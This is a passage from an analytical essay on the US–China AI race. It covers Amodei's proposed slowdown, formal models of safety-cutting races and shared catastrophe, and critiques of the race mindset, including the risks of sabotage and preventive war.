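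The table subtracts three possible delays from these leads. A minus sign means that China is ahead.

| American lead at the start | After a 6-month delay | After a 12-month delay | After a 24-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months (Epoch's average) | 1 | −5 | −17 |
| 9 months (with unreleased models) | 3 | −3 | −15 |
| 13 months (if China could not learn from American models) | 7 | 1 | −11 |

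Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, but the measured American lead would allow about seven to nine months. Under his plan, the longer delay is possible only if China also slows down or the American lead grows.

ChinaTalk gives a fuller version of Casar's point that an American pause would slow China too. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They also buy training data for less a few months later and copy methods that others have already paid to test. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead. If a factor of 16 is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, so American companies could give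 up half their computing power and lose only about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

These numbers describe the recent past much better than they show how much time a slowdown could use. The seven months is an average over many abilities, and according to ChinaTalk, China is closest in agentic coding, where models write and test software largely on their own. That ability matters most for recursive self-improvement, so the lead Amodei wants to use may be shorter than the average. The conversion from computing power into months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would put a sixteenfold advantage at 14 to 29 months. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in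 ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

On this evidence, a government could defend a delay of a few months without much fear of falling behind. A one-year delay would be a bet that Chinese companies depend on American ones about as heavily as ChinaTalk believes.

### A long lead may alarm the rival

The arithmetic also holds only if China does not speed up in response. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese ones worked a quarter faster than before, a seven-month lead would last just over nine months instead of fourteen.

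Beijing's reaction to the essay was hostile. Alberto reports that Xi called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. The hostility is understandable, since Amodei is asking China to accept limits on its AI while the United States restricts its access to chips. Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it is unrealistic to call a government a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. Bauschard fears that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

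Amodei's best answer is that China may want to go faster but lacks the chips. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 top-end Nvidia chips in 2026, against roughly 6.9 million for the United States. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's leaders have so far accepted being a year or two behind in models while they put AI into factories, robots and drones, and that they would be unlikely to accept this if they believed in superintelligence.

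That answer was stronger in November 2025, when Astral Codex Ten published it. The head of a leading American company has since said publicly, where Chinese officials can read it, that whoever leads in AI could dominate everyone else. Chip controls may prevent a sprint, but they do nothing to prevent sabotage or a blockade of Taiwan, and they could make both more tempting. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing, according to the op-ed in The New Indian Express. That balance looks wrong if the aim is to give China its own reason to slow down.

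### A national lead is not national control

Bauschard's deeper objection resembles the objection to Cruz's killer robots. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China he treats the same systems as weapons that obey a government. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and armies.

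The passage Bauschard quotes contains part of the reply. Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their systems, then considers what they could do if they kept control. He fears both outcomes, so he isn't assuming that the systems will obey. He also doesn't need to claim that a lead brings control, since he wants the lead to give American companies time to work on control before anyone else builds the same system.

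This reply works only if a lack of time is what holds alignment research back. Seven months would help a great deal if researchers already knew roughly what to do, but very little if they were missing a basic idea. Hubinger said in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei writes in his second essay that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

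The promise to stop also conflicts with the China clause. If the lead ran out before the alignment problem was solved, American companies would have to speed up again under the clause but stop under the promise. Amodei does not say which would take precedence. Nearly everyone agrees that a country with months to spare should use some of them. The hard case is when none are left, and he would then have to accept either the race argument or unilateral restraint.

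### Who gains from slowing down

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would be among the firms setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. When the essay appeared, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Limiting the pace of development can protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. Agreements among competitors to limit progress resemble a cartel, which is why they need an exemption from antitrust law, and curbs on distillation would hurt Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

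The same suspicion falls on people who want to go faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the Chinese threat to seek military contracts and lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when they questioned him about Facebook's misuse of personal data. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War".

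We can't tell which side is right from motive alone, but we can use it to decide what to check. A company that wanted regulation mainly to shut out competitors would probably ask for one weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. In the second essay, Amodei asks for nearly the opposite. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says that states should be free to go further in most areas, that obeying the law should not shield companies from liability, and that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But thezvi also reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This is better evidence for Karpf's worry than the share sale is, because the evaluators were supposed to make it possible to check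 every other promise.

thezvi suggests a more direct test, which is to ask Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The highest level of his own plan for China is a full pause, yet he calls pausing undesirable partly because of the benefits AI would bring, and those would be lost whether or not China joined. If he would refuse even then, the fear of China is not his main reason for continuing to build.

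## The claim that racing makes AI unavoidably dangerous

Amodei's plan would give American companies a few months in which to be careful. Many critics of the race expect catastrophe once those months run out. They argue that a developer can believe the extinction warning, wish the race would stop and still cut corners on safety, because holding back alone would only let someone else win. If that is true of every developer, racing would make AI unavoidably dangerous. The danger would not come from greed or ignorance, so replacing the people in charge would not remove it.

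Two formal models make this claim precise enough to check. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who gain speed by giving up safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding whether to deploy a system that could ruin both. In each model, rational players run risks that all of them would rather avoid. But how large those risks are, and whether the players have to run them, depends on a few assumptions that are easy to miss without following the derivations.

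### Buying speed with safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each then chooses a safety level *k* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *k*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If *µ* is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by dropping precautions. If *µ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

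Only the winner's precautions affect what happens next. With probability *k* the winner's AI works as intended, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who builds the AI. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster, which is the view of anyone who thinks life under a Chinese superintelligence would be no better than death. The model leaves out teams that would prefer the disaster.

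The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *k*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *ek*, the difference between winning and watching someone else win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The gain, *εek*/*µ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, when

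*k* = *µ*/(*en*),

with complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity makes it more attractive to snatch a win from someone else. More teams make each one less likely to win, so a team is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the temptation to be careless stays the same.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams can take precautions and still have a chance of winning, while weak teams can win only if they take risks.

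If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *k*, the runner-up has to drop its own safety below *k* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *k* − *Δ* to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*k*. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as *k* is no greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety level at *Δ*/*e*. Two teams with nearly equal capabilities therefore take almost no precautions, even if both are excellent.

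For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk of disaster is 0, 33 or 42 per cent, depending only on what the teams know. If they know nothing, *k* = 2/2 = 1 and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c*/2. The stronger team always wins, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is one third. If each team knows both capabilities, the winner is completely safe when the gap between them is at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. The risk averages 5/9 in the other three quarters, so it is 5/12 overall.

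The table applies the formulas to this case and four others.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

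In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues say that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The body of the paper qualifies this. Teams knowing nothing is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but when *µ* and *e* are both low, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the fourth row. Adding teams does not always increase the danger either. With private knowledge, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

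Lower enmity always reduces the risk, but it may not eliminate it. With two teams, private knowledge and *µ* = 2, the risk falls only to about 8 per cent as enmity approaches zero. A team that took more care would start losing to weaker teams that take less, so it still neglects safety even though it hardly cares who wins.

These results do not show that racing makes AI unavoidably dangerous. Disaster becomes certain only as *µ* approaches zero, when recklessness alone decides the race. In the last row, two teams with the greatest enmity the model allows run a risk of at most 10 per cent. The result therefore depends on the assumption that dropping precautions makes a team much faster, and nobody has measured how large this effect is in AI. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines its size, though they suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward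 for taking risks. They also recommend that teams merge, share discoveries and build trust.

The model also optimistically assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. That may be false of superintelligence. The model covers only the danger that competition adds, but a company with no plan for aligning a superintelligence would be in danger even without rivals.

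### When luck matters

In the first model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The state with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead)). At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of half a point wins 62 per cent of the time. At 10 it wins 99 per cent of the time, and at infinity the model is the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

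The race is safer when luck matters more and decisiveness is lower. As decisiveness falls to zero, giving up safety hardly improves a state's chances of winning, so both states take full precautions. Luck also affects whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. With this knowledge, some states find that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others find that they are close and cut corners. In the main simulation, this is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, close rivals have less reason to cut corners, and safety improves more when laggards know they are behind.

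Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The model predicts that Washington would have been more cautious if Moscow had been far ahead and proved it. Sputnik is the opposite case. The Soviet Union launched the satellite publicly in October 1957, the two countries turned out to be close, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. The authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is true.

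American and Chinese AI developers are closer to the Sputnik case. They publish test results for the models they release, and the gap is small. It is harder to judge whether the race is also decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as the route to a technology becomes clearer, giving the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 American officials could forecast when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily, and later went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, the pressure to neglect safety will be greatest near the end, when mistakes do the most harm. Hype can have the same effect if states come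 to believe the route is clear when it isn't.

The simulated risk goes up when the model is extended so that the loser's precautions count as well. In the basic model the loser cannot cause a disaster, but a developer can do harm without winning, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The risk is higher in the extension because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and therefore takes less, and because losers tend to be the weaker and more reckless side.

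### How a shared catastrophe cancels out

In both of these models, fear of disaster still restrains the players to some extent. Tan argues that it may not restrain them at all.

Two states can each deploy AGI. It is worth *V* if it is aligned, and deploying it costs *I*. The probability that it is aligned is *π*. If it is misaligned, each state suffers damage *D*, whether or not it was the one that deployed. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

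- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A state deploys when leading is better than following. The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other, leaving (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. This is positive once *V* exceeds

*V*ₚ = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

which Tan calls the preemption threshold. It does not contain *D*. A state that expects to suffer the catastrophe either way has no reason to let it affect the choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

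The survival threshold is the value at which deploying becomes worthwhile in itself, meaning that the leader's payoff is above zero:

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*).

This does contain *D*. When *V* lies between the two thresholds, a state expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs 8, the chance of alignment is 80 per cent, and the winner keeps the whole prize. If the damage is 100, the preemption threshold is 8/0.8 = 10 and the survival threshold is (8 + 20)/0.8 = 35. With the same damage and an AGI worth 20, leading brings 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and following brings −20, so each state prefers to lead. If the damage is 1,000, leading brings −192 and following brings −200. The advantage of leading is still 8 and the preemption threshold is still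 10, but the survival threshold rises to 260.

This is why a larger catastrophe widens the range of reckless deployment. States don't become any more eager to deploy. The prize would have to be much larger to justify the risk, but they deploy at the same point as before, so more of their deployments are reckless. (Two of Tan's proofs contain slips. One states a condition for the suicide region that does not follow from the thresholds, and the other gets a sign wrong. With a winner who takes everything, the region exists for any *D* above zero and grows as *D* grows, so the conclusion stands.)

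The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still affects the result. At a 40 per cent chance of alignment, the preemption threshold doubles to 20, because the leader is less likely to collect the prize. Misalignment therefore matters to a state in this model mainly as a risk that the AI will not deliver the prize.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm of nuclear war counts only against attacking and raises the threshold for doing so. Tan argues that waiting offers no such protection in the AGI race.

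The pressure grows if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. Going first then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 if the damage is 100 and 50 if the damage is 1,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It lowers the preemption threshold from 10 to 3.75 in the first case, and in the second the state would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first. So the people most afraid of a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to hurry. Cruz's claim that China sets no safety limits would justify such a premium if it were true, but if both states believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

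### The rival who never waits

*D* cancels because, in Tan's comparison, if a state waits, its rival will certainly deploy a system that is just as likely to be misaligned. The winner does not have to take everything, since *D* drops out whenever the follower's share is below one half. A small share only keeps the threshold low.

A RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from misalignment outweighed the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins. Tan's own model formalizes the futility reply by treating the rival's acceleration, once the race is under way, as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

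Suppose instead, as in the earlier games, that the other side holds back with probability *q*, and that if neither state deploys, both get 0. Waiting then exposes a state to an expected loss of (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*, while deploying still exposes it to the full (1 − *π*)*D*, so the two losses no longer cancel. If the winner takes everything, a state deploys only when *V* exceeds (*I* + *q*(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With the same numbers as before, this gives the following thresholds.

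| Chance that the rival holds back | Threshold if the damage is 100 | Threshold if the damage is 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (Tan's case) | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 35 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 135 |
| 100% (the nuclear case) | 35 | 260 |

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the other state will hold back, the prospect of a larger catastrophe can deter a rational state from going ahead. An AGI worth 20 is above the threshold for going ahead if the damage is 100, but below it if the damage is 1,000. Many people would put the damage from extinction far above 1,000 on this scale, so an even smaller chance of restraint would be enough. The paper's most striking result therefore holds only if each state is practically certain that the other will go ahead.

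Tan could answer that such certainty is reasonable near the end of a race. But the rival also has to hold back permanently, or at least long enough to matter. If it waits a month and then deploys the same system, the catastrophe again happens in both of the scenarios being compared.

The comparison also omits the possibility that an extra month might make the system safer. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, but uses the same chance for the leader and the follower. Suppose that a rival allowed to go first would deploy somewhat later, with an 85 per cent chance of alignment instead of 80. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 0.05*D*, or 50 if the damage *D* is 1,000, against an advantage of 8 from leading. This is the saviour premium in reverse, and it gives a frightened state a reason to wait. The paper compares payoffs only at the moment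 of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research, so it assumes rather than proves that waiting has no value.

Tan concedes part of this in the paper's section on monitoring. If a state could verify that its rival was far from being able to deploy, Tan writes, it could ignore the threat of preemption and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. The danger would return at the end, when a state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Monitoring would thus give the leader time early on but might set off a sprint later, much as information does in a decisive race.

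Other models differ on how a rival would respond. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races for risky technologies, concludes that a lagging state does not use such a technology before catching up if the enmity is moderate or the state is not very capable. A Chinese government seven months behind would then be more likely to show restraint than Tan allows, though perhaps not if it feared American domination. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan reasons similarly, using a different model. But if a firm in Dziuda and her coauthors'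 model can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that when firms can see and respond to each other's moves, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

### Liability and a shared prize

Tan does not regard reckless deployment as inevitable either, and proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a liability that does not cancel out because only the leader pays it. A regulator would require each developer to hand over a large sum before deployment. With a liability of *P*, the preemption threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*)/*π* if the winner takes everything. In the example with damage of 100, a liability of 20 would raise the threshold from 10 to 15. A liability of 200 would raise it to 60, the level a planner would choose if they counted the damage to both states. Tan therefore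 recommends a liability of twice the damage *D*.

Nobody could post twice the cost of human extinction, as Tan acknowledges, and nobody would be left to collect damages. The developer would therefore lose the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This is a better design than the one in the equation, where the developer pays only if the system turns out to be misaligned. If the developer paid in every case, a sum of 40 would have the same effect as 200. Tan's planner also counts only two players. Including the damage to everyone else would raise both the right threshold and the liability.

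An American regulator could hold a deposit from Anthropic or OpenAI, but no institution could confiscate one from the United States or China against its will. Liability is therefore a plausible remedy for a race between companies in one country, but a much weaker one for a race between countries, such as the one in the title of the president's AI plan.

Liability also works only if developers respond to the size of a penalty. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar response in pairs of people. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.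 The researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference.

The state of the race did predict unsafe choices. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. These were exploratory findings made after the planned tests had failed, and people playing a short game may behave differently from a government with advisers. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that larger penalties would slow a developer who was behind. Players also tended to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it, which gives some reason for hope.

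Tan's second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower's share *S* is large enough, there is little to gain by going first. In the example, the threshold reaches the planner's 60 when the follower gets about 42 per cent, and at 50 per cent neither state would want to lead, because the leader alone bears the cost of deployment. Tan suggests a treaty based on the idea of a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute exceptional profits from AI. But states race in this model because the winner will dominate the loser completely, and a winner that dominant could break the promise. The treaty is more credible if AGI brings great wealth without complete dominance, although there would then be less reason to race for it.

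For the same reason, Tan expects little from warning shots, meaning disasters that hurt many people but leave the race intact. Such a disaster might convince both states that *D* is larger, but that belief would not move the preemption threshold, and with a saviour premium it could speed them up. Amodei's change of mind after the attack on Hugging Face is slight evidence against this view. A frightening event can change what rivals expect of each other as well as how bad they think a catastrophe would be. In the extended version of Tan's model, a small change in what they expect of each other has a large effect.

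The models do make a strong case for a weaker claim, that racing can lead well-informed people who dread a catastrophe to take risks that none of them would take alone. This happens when precautions slow developers down a lot, rivals are close, and each is nearly sure that the other will go ahead. Good intentions will not protect anyone from this pressure, which is a serious objection to any company that asks for trust because it means well. The strength of the pressure depends on the number of competitors, how much they fear each other's victory, and what each expects the others to do, all of which governments can influence.

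Critics of the race should prefer the weaker claim in any case. If racing were unavoidable, holding back would save nobody, and a government that believed this might as well try to win.

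## The claim that the race mindset is itself the danger

Critics of the race mindset object to the belief that there is a race, which they say leads people to take risks they would otherwise refuse and may start the race they fear. A government that holds this belief can decide that it might as well try to win, even when nobody is racing it. If officials in Washington believe that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence, they will hurry even if it isn't, and Beijing will see them hurry.

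Many of these critics also think the belief is false. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, titled his 2026 book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Whether the belief is true is a separate question from whether it does harm, since a true belief can also lead to disaster.

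### A crowd on thin ice

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made an early version of the argument in "AI Is Not an Arms Race", which Time published the day after the extinction statement of May 2023. She writes that in a classic arms race, two sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains on the other, but neither can stop because whoever stops will lose. One side could still win in principle. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so a side can lose by rushing.

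Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that although the ice may break if he sprints, Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would.

She gives no numbers, but a small example shows how much the value of second place matters. Suppose Ann and Bob are on the ice. Arriving first is worth 1 and drowning 0. If both walk or both sprint, each is equally likely to arrive first, and a lone sprinter always beats a walker. The ice never breaks if both walk, but it breaks 20 per cent of the time if one sprints and 40 per cent if both do. If it breaks, both drown. The table gives Ann's average result.

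| Value of second place | Both walk | Only Ann sprints | Only Bob sprints | Both sprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If second place is worth 0.8, Ann does better by walking whatever Bob does, which is the opposite of an arms race. If it is worth 0.2, she does better by sprinting whatever Bob does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. The ice is equally dangerous in both cases. Someone convinced that the contest has only one winner will value second place at close to zero. If Ann and Bob both wrongly believe this, they will both sprint, and take a 40 per cent risk of drowning to avoid a small loss.

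The example also shows that the critics need to prove Ann's belief false as well as dangerous. If second place really is almost worthless, she would be foolish to change her mind just because the belief is dangerous. Grace lists other questions that matter, including how much going slower improves safety, how far one party's precautions protect everyone else, and how others respond. People with a race mindset tend to assume answers to all of these in advance.

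She adds that the answer can differ between a company and the public. For most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal. Talk of an arms race makes it sound as if everyone has a stake in their contest.

### How the belief could fulfil itself

Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. It would do so through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Washington builds data centres and restricts chip exports to protect itself. Beijing cannot be sure that this is defensive, so it speeds up its own work. Washington takes this as proof that it was right, and each round of investment makes the contest more real.

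Other writers have made the same charge. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics who said that the story exaggerated China's abilities and fed a self-reinforcing militarisation. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors to a Cambridge collection of essays thought the framing's accuracy mattered less than its power to become self-fulfilling. A great power can overestimate a rival in this way, as the United States did during the missile gap of the late 1950s, when it hurried to match a Soviet force that barely existed.

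But the critics' two main claims, that China is not racing to superintelligence and that talk of a race produces one, are in tension. American companies and officials have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. If China is still not racing to superintelligence, then nine years of this talk have not led it to start.

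They could answer that most of the earlier talk was about markets and weapons, and that the official call for a race to AGI came only in November 2024. There is also a small sign that Chinese policy is shifting. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but that the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 includes the phrase "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". One cautious phrase is weak evidence, and nothing shows that American talk prompted it. The mechanism is plausible, but its effect on Chinese policy so far looks small.

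### What the belief does to safety work

The effects on safety work are easier to observe. Rendall and colleagues argue that rivals keep secrets, which makes joint safety research and public debate about the risks harder. This is a loss because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

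That example also counts against the critics, since it shows that intense rivals can still cooperate on safety. AI may be a harder case, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. A state that expects a few months' lead to be decisive would hesitate to share such a method.

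Race talk can also weaken cautious people in the rival country. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. People in Washington face similar pressure. When Bernie Sanders called for cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

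Within the United States, critics say the race mindset makes safety rules seem like surrender, because officials stop weighing a rule's benefits and drawbacks and ask only whether it helps China. Arbel and Tokson think this puts real pressure on some laboratories and gives others "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Two years later, the Speaker of the House made much the same argument against federal safeguards.

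Companies that expected the bill to cost them money would probably have fought it even without the China argument, so the race language may have been a convenient way to present an objection they already had. The race mindset can also favour regulation. Transformer describes Biden administration officials who restricted chip exports because they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Nvidia called such controls "misguided". The belief seems to encourage rules that slow the rival and discourage rules that slow a country's own companies, as most safety rules do.

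### Sabotage and preventive war

Katzke and Futerman instead accept the racers' assumptions and ask what a well-informed rival would do. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear state, China would have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. American advocates of racing have told China as much. In a 2024 essay they quote, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the dominance the United States had after the Cold War.

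A rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope that the fighting stayed short of all-out war. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader.

Better security does not remove the problem. If China can steal the weights of American models (the numbers a model learns in training), it can keep up, and the United States loses a lead it spent a lot of money to build. If security prevents theft, China loses a cheap way to keep up and has more reason to attack. Concentrating the work in a few guarded places also makes it easier to bomb.

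Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and all of them undermine the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide its project. But an effort on that scale would leave traces in construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
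- China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win. But that would mean a very close race, without the spare months that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

Even if the race did not lead to war, the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires would make loss of control more likely, because researchers would have little time to develop new ways of controlling the system. If they did keep control, the few people directing the superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over China. They could then more easily carry out a coup, and the country might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

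This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that winning the race would make the United States safe. It does not show that racing is worse than letting China race alone, since a Chinese superintelligence might also escape control, and if the Chinese government kept control of it, that would be the outcome that those who favor racing fear most. Katzke and Futerman can get from "racing is very dangerous" to "do not race" only if the rival would also hold back, which is why much of their case depends on the race being a trust dilemma.

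Rendall and colleagues list more reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear state bombing another's data centres over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an attack would be more likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion had begun. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

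They also worry about an unplanned war. Nobody can measure AI capabilities as precisely as they can count missiles and planes, so both sides may believe they would win. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might let AI help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system was an early step in that direction. Even a mistaken fear that AI had made a first strike possible could make governments quick to fire.

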